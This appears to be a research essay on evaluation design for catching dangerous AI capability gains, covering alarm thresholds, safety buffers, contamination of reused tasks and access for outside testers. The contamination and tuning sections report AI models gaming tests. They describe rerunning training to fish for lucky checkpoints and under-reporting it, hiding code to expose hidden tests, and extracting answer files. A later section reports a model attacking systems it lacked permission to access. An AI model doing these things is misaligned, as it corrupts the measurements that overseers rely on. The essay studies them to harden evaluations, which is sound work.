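These figures depend heavily on the background pass rate. At a rate of 2%, the three-pass alarm goes off falsely 4.6% of the time, about six times as often as at 1%. The team can estimate the rate by rerunning the old model, but the estimate will be imprecise because passes are rare. Four passes in 400 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%, and at 2.5% the false-alarm rate is nearly 8%.

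The false alarm rate also depends on how many tries the model gets at each task. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could easily be improved. This is a sensible way to catch rare successes, but it also gives an unchanged model more chances to pass by luck. If the model has a 1% chance of passing a task on each try, it has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries, and the three-pass alarm would then go off 75% of the time. Anthropic's alarm was much less sensitive to luck because it required passes on at least half the tasks. A team that allows ten tries needs to measure the background rate with ten tries too.

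By the same calculation, if reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five genuine passes, the improved model's chance of setting off the three-pass alarm falls from 78% to 63%.

### Tasks that models pass or fail together

Real tasks are rarely independent. Five hacking tasks may all require the model to keep track of a large network, so a model that learns to do this may pass all five at once. Suppose the 40 tasks form eight families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The equivalent number of independent tasks is

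*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the size of each family and *r* is the correlation. That gives 40 ÷ 3, or about 13.

The exact effect on the alarm depends on how the correlation arises. In one simple case, each family has a 50% chance of behaving like a single task, so that the model passes or fails all five together. Otherwise its tasks are independent. The three-pass alarm then goes off falsely about 4% of the time, up from 0.75%, and catches the improved model 57% of the time, down from 78%.

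Counting task families works better than counting total passes. If the alarm goes off when a model passes at least one task in each of two families, the false-alarm rate is about 2% and the detection rate is 64%, both better than when any three passes set it off. This rule would miss a model that had become very good at only one family of tasks. The team could also raise the alarm whenever a model passes every task in a family, but that would bring the false-alarm rate above 5%. It's better to have somebody read the records of those runs before deciding whether to raise the alarm, which takes an afternoon.

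The correlation of 0.5 is a guess. The team can't measure it on the library's own tasks while models fail nearly all of them, so the team has to estimate it from easier tasks of the same kinds.

### How far below the danger line

The alert has to come early enough for people to respond. In the worst case, models reach the alert level the day after a test. The team finds out at the next test, and models keep improving while it responds. The model may also be more capable than the test showed, because of the elicitation gap. The safety buffer has to cover all of this:

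buffer in doublings = (months between tests + months to respond) ÷ doubling time + log2(elicitation gap)

Suppose the team tests every three months, needs three months to respond, and expects models' time horizon (the length of tasks they can do) to double every 3.6 months. Suppose also that a determined user could get the model to do tasks twice as long as the testers could. The buffer is then 6 ÷ 3.6 + 1, or about 2.7 doublings, so the alert level should be the dangerous time horizon divided by about 6.3. If a horizon of 160 hours would be dangerous, the alarm should go off at about 25 hours. The best models in November 2026 had a horizon of about 40 hours, so that alarm should already have gone off.

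Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Alert level must be below the danger line by a factor of |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3 |
| Testing every month | 4.3 |
| Doubling time of 197 days | 3.8 |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 8.3 |
| Nine months to respond | 20 |
| Sevenfold elicitation gap | 22 |

The team controls only the time between tests, and even that depends on when developers release models. METR has measured the doubling time, but its estimates range from 89 to 197 days and apply mainly to software tasks. The response time is a guess until the organisation has practised responding. It should include the time the test takes, which is at least one to two weeks for METR. The elicitation gap is also a guess, although UK AISI found that a larger budget raised the hacking horizon from two hours to 14, so a sevenfold gap is possible. The danger line is the most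 uncertain number, because nobody has observed what length of task a model must be able to do before it can cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measured its buffer in computing power instead of months. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computing power, and every three months to catch later improvements. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model that just missed the alarm at one test could grow fourfold before the next, and by another factor of 1.5 while the tests ran. The buffer needed no allowance for response time because Anthropic had promised to pause. In the example above, a developer that really would pause could cut the buffer from 6.3 to about 3.6. An outside organisation can't make this cut, because the models it watches keep improving while it responds.

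The formula also assumes steady progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which came two months after Opus 4.6, brought 6 to 8.6 months of improvement at the earlier rate. The author read the scores off a graph and says they may be wrong. If the estimate is right, the buffer would have to rise from 6.3 to between 14 and 23 to cover the extra 4 to 6.6 months of progress.

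Setting the alarm to go off after a few passes on very hard tasks provides some of this buffer. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles, and every task in the library takes a person 160 hours. A model that passes 10% of them then has a horizon of about 18 hours, one-ninth of a 160-hour danger line. If the odds instead fall to a quarter with each doubling, the horizon is about 53 hours, a third of the danger line, which leaves too little buffer. If an attacker needs only an occasional success, a 10% pass rate on tasks as hard as the dangerous act may already be dangerous.

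### What to measure

The alarm can be a count of passes or a comparison with human experts. A count is quick and easy to check, but three passes mean little to anyone who hasn't studied the tasks. A comparison with experts is easier to understand. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that if a beginner with a model still performs well below expert level on key tasks, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that only near-expert performance is dangerous. Expert level also varies between tests, as the average expert scores 79% on one of the laboratory tests in METR's template and only 38.4% on another.

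Measuring how much a model helps novices comes closest to measuring what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) finds that its members' biological thresholds are mostly variations on whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. But the companies do not define "significant", and they compare the model with different baselines. OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic online resources from 2023, and others whatever was currently available.

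A moving baseline can hide a large change. If each new model makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the last one did, three releases together more than double the success rate, though no single release does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". A fixed baseline can become outdated as other tools improve, and it can put a careful company at a disadvantage. A warning system should still use a fixed baseline, because the system's purpose is to show how far models have come. A company can consider what rivals' models already offer when it decides how to respond.

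Trials with novices are too slow and too small to be the main alarm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12%, a trial needs about 350 people in each group, more than twice as many as Hong and colleagues had in their whole laboratory trial.

Expert judgement can cover things that no test measures, such as whether a model's odd approach to a problem would work in practice. But it is also the easiest kind of evidence to distort, and specialists badly overestimated how many people would finish that laboratory trial. To make judgement more rule-like, the team can ask several experts separately, before they talk to each other, how likely the model is to have the capability. It could then trigger the alert if the median answer is above, for example, 10%.

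Developers also set thresholds on training compute or estimated risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model can do, so it is useful mainly for deciding which models to test. People ultimately care about risk, and aviation regulators use decades of accident data to set limits on the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers have almost no comparable data.

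The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on a single test to decide whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. That is good advice for a tripwire, but one strong signal should be enough for an alert. If two independent tests each detect 80% of dangerous changes, requiring a positive result from both before raising an alert catches only 64% of those changes, while requiring a positive result from either catches 96%.

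### A missed danger or a needless delay

The number of passes that should trigger the alarm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being improved enough to pass 10% of the tasks, and is otherwise unchanged. Lowering the alarm level from three passes to two then causes about 4.8 more false alarms per 100 models tested and catches about 1.4 more improved models. The lower level is better if missing an improved model is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as responding to a false alarm.

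If an alarm leads to two weeks of extra testing, missing a dangerous change is almost certainly worse than testing unnecessarily. The Frontier Model Forum reaches the same conclusion without calculating this, and says developers may choose to test too many models thoroughly rather than too few. The answer is less clear if an alarm delays a major release by three months. Users go without a helpful product, a rival with weaker safeguards may gain customers, and after two or three false alarms people will stop taking alarms seriously.

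The team can solve much of this problem by making its first response to an alarm inexpensive. It can set the alarm at two passes and, when the alarm goes off, run a second set of 40 tasks kept in reserve. It raises a full alert only if the model passes at least two of those as well. An unchanged model triggers a full alert 0.4% of the time and the improved model 85% of the time, both better than with a single alarm at three passes. Running all 80 tasks from the start, with the alarm at four, would catch the improved model 96% of the time but double the cost of every test. Both results assume independent tasks, so the reserve set should come from different task families than the first set.

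### Are fixed numbers false precision?

Some people who have tried to use fixed thresholds are now sceptical of them. Anthropic (2026) explained when it rewrote its policy in February that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It put safeguards in place anyway, but found that its uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

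*Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's highest threshold for AI that improves itself would trigger too late and that nobody can measure its indicators. It proposes halting development when an independent body judges that models have reached a two-month time horizon on METR's measure. Two months of full-time work is about 320 hours, so dividing by a buffer of 6.3 gives an alert level of about 50 hours. At the current pace, models would go from 40 hours to 50 in a little over a month. But the proposal depends on having tasks long enough to measure a two-month horizon, and for much of 2026 METR could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

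The sceptics are right that a precise tripwire can make a guess look like a measurement, since nobody knows that a 320-hour horizon is dangerous and a 300-hour one is safe. Their objection is much weaker against the alert level, because an alert only requires people to look more closely and start preparing. Three passes is a somewhat arbitrary place to start, but choosing any reasonable number in advance is better than arguing about it under a deadline. Anthropic's July policy suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, before the one for automated research.

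Even an alert level set in advance has to change as the team learns more. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. Moving the threshold once is reasonable, but if a company raises it after every alarm, the alarm no longer works as a warning. Each doubling of the alert level removes 3.6 months of warning at the current pace. Whoever approves the change should have to state how much warning time remains, and should set the new level before anyone tests the next model.

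## Keeping reused tasks from being spoiled

An alarm set at three passes out of 40 makes sense only if the tasks are as hard for the next model as they were for the last one. Reuse can spoil a task in five ways:

- The task or its answer enters a model's training data.
- A developer keeps the prompts that testers send to its servers.
- A developer trains its models on similar tasks.
- People tune a model to raise its score, without seeing any answers.
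- The model finds the answer during the test.

### False alarms and missed ones

A leaked answer usually causes a false alarm. In the 40-task library from the last section, an unchanged model has a 1% chance of passing each task. If a task's answer has leaked, that chance might rise to 80%, which is close to the pass rate that *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured on one medical test after an AI agent had found the answer online.

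| Leaked tasks out of 40 | Chance that an unchanged model sets off the three-pass alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% |
| 1 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 87% |

A leak that would barely change the score on an ordinary test can therefore ruin a warning system. If four answers leak from a 1,000-question exam, the score rises by at most 0.4 percentage points.

After a few false alarms, people may start to assume that every pass is a leak, which is more dangerous than the false alarms themselves. If reviewers dismiss half of the genuine passes as leaks, the improved model from the last section sets off the alarm only 32% of the time, down from 78%. The written rule should require evidence of a leak, such as a web page in the model's search log that contains the answer, before anyone discounts a pass. General suspicion is not enough, because after a year of reuse somebody can raise it about any task.

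### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows how badly reused tasks can be spoiled. It is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. In each one, a model must fix a fault, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and most developers reported scores on it. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

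The problems and the human fixes had always been public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce a fix or the wording of a problem for some of the tasks. Gemini reproduced one fix, with the right line numbers, from little more than the problem's ID.

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the instructions never mentioned. The model's private reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

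Later scores show the same clue. OpenAI's reviewers found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems they audited. If no model could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench and treats the benchmark as saturated, attributing the remaining failures to noise. If that score is for the Verified set, the model passed about 50 of the faulty problems. It may have guessed what the tests required for some of them, but it is unlikely to have done so for all 50.

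A team can build in this clue by adding decoys to its library. These are tasks whose recorded answer nobody could work out, such as a random six-digit number. A model that gives that number has almost certainly seen the answer key. The team should store decoys with the real tasks but leave the decoys out of the alarm count. Decoys detect only leaked answers, so a clean result doesn't show that the questions are still secret.

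### What the developer receives and trains on

Tasks kept off the web can still reach the developer. When testers use a commercial API, they send the developer the full instructions, and the developer's servers produce every step of the attempt. If the developer keeps these records, they could accidentally end up in the next model's training data. A successful attempt is the worst one to leak because it contains a working solution. Outsiders can't measure how often this happens because they can't see the records or the training data.

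Training on similar tasks is harder to judge because it can teach a real ability. If a developer trains a model on thousands of simulated break-ins and the model then breaks into the library's practice networks, the team should treat that as a warning, because how the model learned makes no difference to a victim. The pass is misleading only if what the model learned works on tasks in the library's format but not in real break-ins. To check, the team can write a few tasks about the same threat that look quite different, for example with other software and another way of reporting the result.

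Testers also need to know when a test was written. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported results from a new test of whether a model given a very hard task attacks systems it has no permission to access. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended it to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training and how one of them related to training. These tests measure conduct, but the same information would also help people interpret capability scores. Developers should publish it for every test from the start.

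### METR's public and private tasks

In March 2026 METR checked whether models did better on the public tasks in its time-horizon suite. Instructions and solutions were public for 34 of the 228 tasks (about 15%), along with requests not to train on them. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the time horizon by no more than 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

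Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the scores were legitimate because RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at other optimisation tasks. If METR is right, the 40% mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the result when few tasks are hard enough for the best model.

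That reading is reasonable, but the comparison can't confirm it, because leaked solutions, practice on similar tasks and a real improvement at optimisation would all have produced the same scores. A few new, unpublished optimisation tasks from METR would have helped distinguish these explanations. The check also can't detect leaks through a developer's servers, because METR runs its private tasks through those servers too.

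At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 40% cut in the time horizon shifts a forecast by less than three months. The dispute matters much more for an alarm that depends on the hardest tasks, since four leaked solutions could set it off. Kinniment and colleagues have since updated METR's measurements with longer tasks, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to the horizons METR published in November.

### Tuning to a hidden score

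A test can lose its value even if every question and answer stays secret. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions and learns only the score of each set. They then reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50 and take the majority answer to each question. These combined answers will get about 79 questions right, although the same person would get only about 50 right on 100 new questions.

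Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why reusing a test spoils it in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Researchers building a prediction model set aside some data, called a holdout set, to test it on. The first test is fair because the model was built without that data. If the researchers change the model in response to the result and test again, the new model depends partly on the holdout set. After enough rounds, they have fitted the model to the peculiarities of that set.

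The more a team reveals about each result, the more reuse can spoil a task. If the team has told a developer *k* yes-or-no facts about earlier results, there are 2^*k* possible messages, and the developer could build a different model in response to each. The chance of a misleading result is then at most 2^*k* times the chance for a model built with no feedback.

Suppose that chance starts at 0.75%. If the developer learns only whether the alarm went off at each of three releases, *k* is three and the chance is at most 6%. If the developer sees which of 40 tasks the model passed and failed, there are more than a trillion possible results, and the limit rises above 100%. The risk may still be small, but the calculation no longer guarantees it. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work the team cares about, which is only roughly true of any library.

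Dwork and colleagues designed a remedy called Thresholdout, which compares a result on the researchers' own data with the result on the holdout set. If the two are close, it tells the researchers only that. If they differ, it gives the holdout result with random noise added. Researchers can safely ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as most of their results match the holdout results. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, points to a similar method by Blum and Hardt for competition leaderboards, where entrants see their scores and try again.

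While every model scores zero on the task library, developers can't use the score to tune their models. The risk of tuning begins when a model first passes some tasks, which is also when its developer most wants to know which ones it passed. The team can tell the developer that the model triggered the warning and what kind of ability it showed, but withhold the list of tasks until the team has retired them.

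Testers can mislead themselves in the same way if they improve a harness by trying it on the library's own tasks. The new model may then score higher because the harness suits those tasks. Testers should use separate practice tasks to improve the harness.

AI agents have also begun to tune their work to scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had to invent a new training method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its records that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

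### Answers found during the test

Wang and colleagues tested web-searching agents on six sets of medical questions. On the most exposed set, the main agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy was 19% just before it found an answer and 79% just after.

The effect on the overall scores was small, at most about four percentage points. The agent could have answered many of the questions anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research, an extreme example, visited pages with the answer for 60 of 100 questions, but it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. A library of failed tasks is more vulnerable because the model can't already do the tasks, so nearly every answer it finds can turn a failure into a pass.

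Blocking the sites where people usually post test data doesn't stop agents from finding leaked answers, because leaked questions also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. One agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers on the set where Gemini found 60, probably because it searches curated medical sources. But its leakage rate was 78% on another set, whose questions came from articles in one of those sources.

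An isolated network with a stored copy of useful web pages is safer, and the team may already have set one up to protect the public. Before testing, somebody has to search the copy for the tasks and their answers. The search should also cover the sources the team used to build each task, since an article or code repository can contain the solution without mentioning the test.

Isolating the network doesn't protect a task if the model can find the answer inside that network. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those runs. Testers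 should keep the answer and the grading software on a separate machine that the model can't reach. They should also limit what the grader sends back, because an error message can reveal a hidden test.

### Fresh results and how soon they expire

A model can't remember or look up something that nobody has published. OpenAI therefore built Bio-Probe, an exploratory test, from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis.

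Tests like this are small because unpublished results are hard to get. If each of the 21 results were a single yes-or-no prediction, a model would have to get 15 right to do clearly better than coin-flipping. Bio-Probe could detect a very large improvement between two models but would probably miss a modest one.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to regularly repeat their test on unpublished papers, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Each time, they will need new papers and authors willing to grade and to delay sharing their work.

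Epoch AI's test shows how soon a new research result can become unsuitable for testing models. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for either model to have learned about it in training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. After correcting for Sol's slower training and leaving out gains from rerunning, Owen and Bye found that Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

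GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before the write-up was finished, and both appeared to have memorised details of the paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method. It never named the method in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the abbreviation "SDPO". Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that models had become much better at inventing research methods in one generation, when much of the gain came from remembering the paper.

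The spoiled test was still useful, because even the models that knew the method failed to match the original result. Failing a task after its answer has leaked is stronger evidence of inability than failing it before, although a pass becomes weaker evidence of ability. Owen and Bye reasonably conclude that both having research ideas and carrying them out are still obstacles. A team can therefore keep running leaked tasks while models fail them, provided it stops counting passes towards the alarm.

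### Agreements, marker strings and rewritten tasks

The easiest protection is to put a marker string, a unique run of random characters, in every file of a test. Developers can then remove any file that contains it from their training data. OpenAI recommends doing this and password-protecting any test data posted online. A marker works only if the developer filters for it, and it doesn't catch a forum post that describes the answer in other words. If a model can complete the string from its first half, the file was in its training data, but the file may have been there even if the model can't.

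To keep tasks from leaking through a developer's servers, a team can ask the developer to promise in writing not to store the team's prompts or train on them. Outsiders can't check whether the developer complies. The developer may also be reluctant to agree, because it uses stored prompts to catch customers who misuse the model, and a good test of a dangerous ability looks a lot like misuse.

Testers can instead run the tasks at the developer's premises, on a machine that stores nothing afterwards. That protects the tasks better, provided the testers control the machine, but it makes them more dependent on a company they are supposed to judge. Even for ordinary API access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Tasks are much easier to protect when a model's weights are public, since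 testers can run the model on their own computers without sending the tasks to anyone. A developer with its own task library has to keep the tasks from its training staff, who may work in the same office.

A team can guard against memorised answers by writing a twin of a task, which needs the same skills but has different details, so the original solution is wrong for it. If a model passes the original but keeps failing the twin, it probably memorised the answer. The team has to check every twin as thoroughly as a new task, and a twin offers little protection against a model that has trained on thousands of similar tasks.

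A gap between the two versions can also mean the twin is harder. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and 39% on a version dated June to August 2026. Memory might explain part of that 61-point gap, but the newer version may also be harder. An older model can help separate these two causes if its training ended before either version appeared. Suppose the older model scores 30% on the original and 20% on the twin, while the new model scores 60% and 35%. About 10 points of the new model's 25-point gap are then due to difficulty, and the other 15 may be due to leaks. This comparison only works on tasks the older model sometimes passes, so the team should write twins of some easier tasks too.

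### A rotation plan for 120 tasks

None of these protections is complete, so the team should assume each task will eventually be spoiled and retire it on schedule. Retiring tasks too quickly is expensive and interrupts the record of how successive models did on the same tasks. Using most tasks twice is a workable compromise.

Suppose the team has 120 tasks for one threat and expects to test four releases from the same developer. It divides the tasks into six groups of 20. Groups A to E have the same mix of difficulty and subjects. Group F covers different task families and stays sealed unless the team needs to confirm an alarm.

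| Release | Used once before | New | Retired afterwards | Still sealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A and B | A | C, D, E and F |
| 2 | B | C | B | D, E and F |
| 3 | C | D | C | E and F |
| 4 | D | E | D | F |

Each model attempts 40 tasks. From the second release on, 20 of them are new to the developer and 20 are reused from the previous model's test. The team also runs the previous model on the 20 new tasks, so that it can compare the two models on all 40.

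If a model passes far more of the reused tasks than the new ones, the reused tasks have probably leaked. Comparing groups of 20 tasks can reveal only a large leak. If the model passed five reused tasks and one new task, a split at least that lopsided in favor of the reused tasks would happen by chance about 9% of the time, compared with about 1% if it passed six reused tasks and no new ones.

After two passes, the team opens group F and raises a full alert if the model passes at least one of its 20 tasks. If the tasks are independent and none have leaked, an unchanged model triggers a full alert about 1.1% of the time and the improved model about 81% of the time. The reserve of 40 tasks in the last section had better rates, 0.4% and 85%, but it would leave only 80 tasks for the four releases. The team would then have to use the same 40 tasks for two releases in a row, so the second and fourth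 releases would have no new tasks to reveal a leak.

The team can open the reserve only once, and there is a 22% chance that luck alone will force the team to open it during four releases of unchanged models. The team should therefore write a replacement for F as soon as it opens F, and write another 20 tasks for every release after the fourth, at the cost described earlier.

Sealing a task protects it from leaks, but the task can still become too easy as models improve. If the team writes all 120 tasks at the start and releases come every three months, group E will be nine months old when a model first attempts it. If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will have grown almost sixfold by then. It would be better to write groups D, E and F later and make them harder, while keeping some tasks at the old difficulty levels in each group for comparison.

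A serious leak should override the schedule. If a decoy answer appears or someone finds a task on the web, the team should retire every task stored in the same place, not just the one it noticed.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Keeping tasks secret helps stop models from learning the answers, but it also makes errors in the tasks harder for outsiders to find. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it, and many were still faulty. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, partly because it found fewer signs of leaks there. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken and withdrew the recommendation. It could find these faults because it could inspect the tasks. A private library may have just as many, and a developer has little reason to look hard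 for faults that make its model seem less capable and therefore easier to release.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private but publishes its methods, along with reports on 78 models. Readers can compare models and see how Gray Swan tests them, though they have to trust that the items are sound.

A warning system shouldn't depend only on trust in the organisation that runs it. A few outside experts should be able to inspect all the tasks in confidence, try some themselves and publish their verdict without the developer's approval. The team can also publish a digital fingerprint of each sealed group of tasks, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. When the team later opens the group, outsiders can use the code to confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient task after seeing a result.

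The team should then publish most retired tasks, with their answers and the records of every model's attempts. This is late for anyone who wanted to challenge the first release, but it lets outsiders find the team's mistakes before the team repeats them in the next group of tasks. Some tasks must stay private even then, because their answers would help somebody build a weapon or break into a real system. The outside experts are the only check on those tasks, so the developer should not choose the experts.

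## Testing a new model and telling a jump from steady progress

A library of sound, sealed tasks helps only if somebody runs it while the result can still change a decision. A model's release is the obvious time to test, but by then the developer has made most of the decisions that matter. Testing at four points gives an earlier warning:

| When | What to run | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|
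| At intervals during training | Retired tasks and cheap public tests | How soon the full test must be ready |
| Before employees start using the model | The full library, with safeguards off | Security, monitoring and who gets access |
| Before release | New tasks on the final version, plus tests by outsiders | Whether the model goes on sale, and with which safeguards |
| When better tools appear, or every three months | The tasks the model failed, with the new tools | Safeguards on a model already in use |

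Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Running the whole library on every snapshot would be a mistake, because each test risks leaking the tasks and gives a model that hasn't improved another chance to pass by luck. Retired tasks are good enough at this stage. The team learns something early if a half-trained model passes some of them, but very little if it fails, since much of a model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning late in training.

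The last row of the table is the easiest to neglect. UK AISI found that on SWE-bench, new models running on basic software had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent. Better tools can therefore add as much as a new model does, but testers get no launch announcement when this happens.

### Months of use before release

Developers often use a new model inside the company while still building its safeguards and preparing to sell it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, includes findings from monitoring the model's internal use.

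If the threat is customers misusing the model, the danger begins at release, so testing shortly before release is soon enough. But a thief can steal the weights as soon as they exist, and a model that can automate AI research can speed up work on its successor from the first day staff use it. If the first full test comes after three months of internal use, the safety buffer has to cover those months as well. In the earlier example, the alert level would then have to be about 11 times below the danger line instead of 6.3 times.

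Results from an early version may not hold for the released model. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations to 23 September, 47 days before Anthropic released the model. That left time to act on the result, but the released version had been through further work. A team in this position should rerun a small set of tasks on the final version, mainly to catch a large change.

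### What outside testers get

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the access a respected outside tester gets. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI research ability. METR could also use the model through the API for ten business days and see its reasoning. In that time it ran a few tests, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, a set of conceptual arguments, and an open-ended research task called Sunlight.

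METR based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on earlier trends, and used its own tests as a supplement. This was probably unavoidable, since UK AISI needed two weeks just to improve one harness for hacking tasks, which is as long as METR had for its whole assessment. Ten days is enough to run existing tests, but not to find out how much a determined user could get from the model.

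The 212 scores are useful because a developer would find it hard to make that many results look consistently weak or strong without leaving gaps. Outsiders can also check them cheaply by rerunning a random sample. If 21 of the 212 scores were badly wrong, a sample of ten would have a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 20 would have an 89% chance. But this checks only whether Anthropic reported its tests accurately, and can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks measures.

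METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on it. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) again had ten business days and used five tasks. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so people who cite such a summary as an outside certificate of safety claim more for it than METR does.

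Anthropic proposes a better arrangement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could see a model before its release and watch how staff use it. But if Anthropic keeps the right to edit what they publish, readers will still have reason to discount favourable findings.

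### First passes on a steady trend

Suppose the new model passes five tasks that every earlier model failed. This could be a capability jump, meaning an improvement larger than expected from the recent trend. It could also be steady progress that has reached the difficulty of the library's tasks.

Steady progress can look dramatic on a library of hard tasks. Suppose the library has 40 independent tasks that would each take a person 160 hours, and a model's odds of success fall to a quarter each time task length doubles. Suppose also that a new model comes out every three months, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months throughout.

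| Model | Time horizon | Expected passes out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 hours | 0.6 |
| Second | 36 hours | 1.9 |
| Third | 63 hours | 5.4 |
| Fourth | 113 hours | 13.3 |
| Fifth | 202 hours | 24.5 |

This table shows nothing unusual, but someone who looked only at the passes would see almost none for six months and then suddenly many.

To tell whether the third model is a jump, the team has to work out beforehand how many tasks it would pass if progress were steady. In this example, the trend predicts five passes. With steady progress, the model would pass between two and nine tasks about 94% of the time, and ten or more only about 4% of the time. The range would be wider if models tended to pass or fail certain tasks together.

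Whether the result is a jump or steady progress doesn't affect whether the alarm should go off. Five passes exceed an alert level of three and are just as dangerous whether they arrive early or on schedule. A jump matters afterwards, because the safety buffer and the library's expected lifetime are both based on a growth rate that is now too slow. Before concluding that there was a jump, the team should rule out a leak and a change of harness, and check whether the model also improved on easier tasks, since an improvement on only the hardest tasks would be odd.

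### Putting many tests on one scale

A library of tasks that models fail measures trends poorly, because models that all score zero look equally capable. Testers can instead use a combined index, which pools many tests of different difficulty to place models on one scale.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how to build one from mathematics questions. The method comes from school exams and assumes that

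chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results together.

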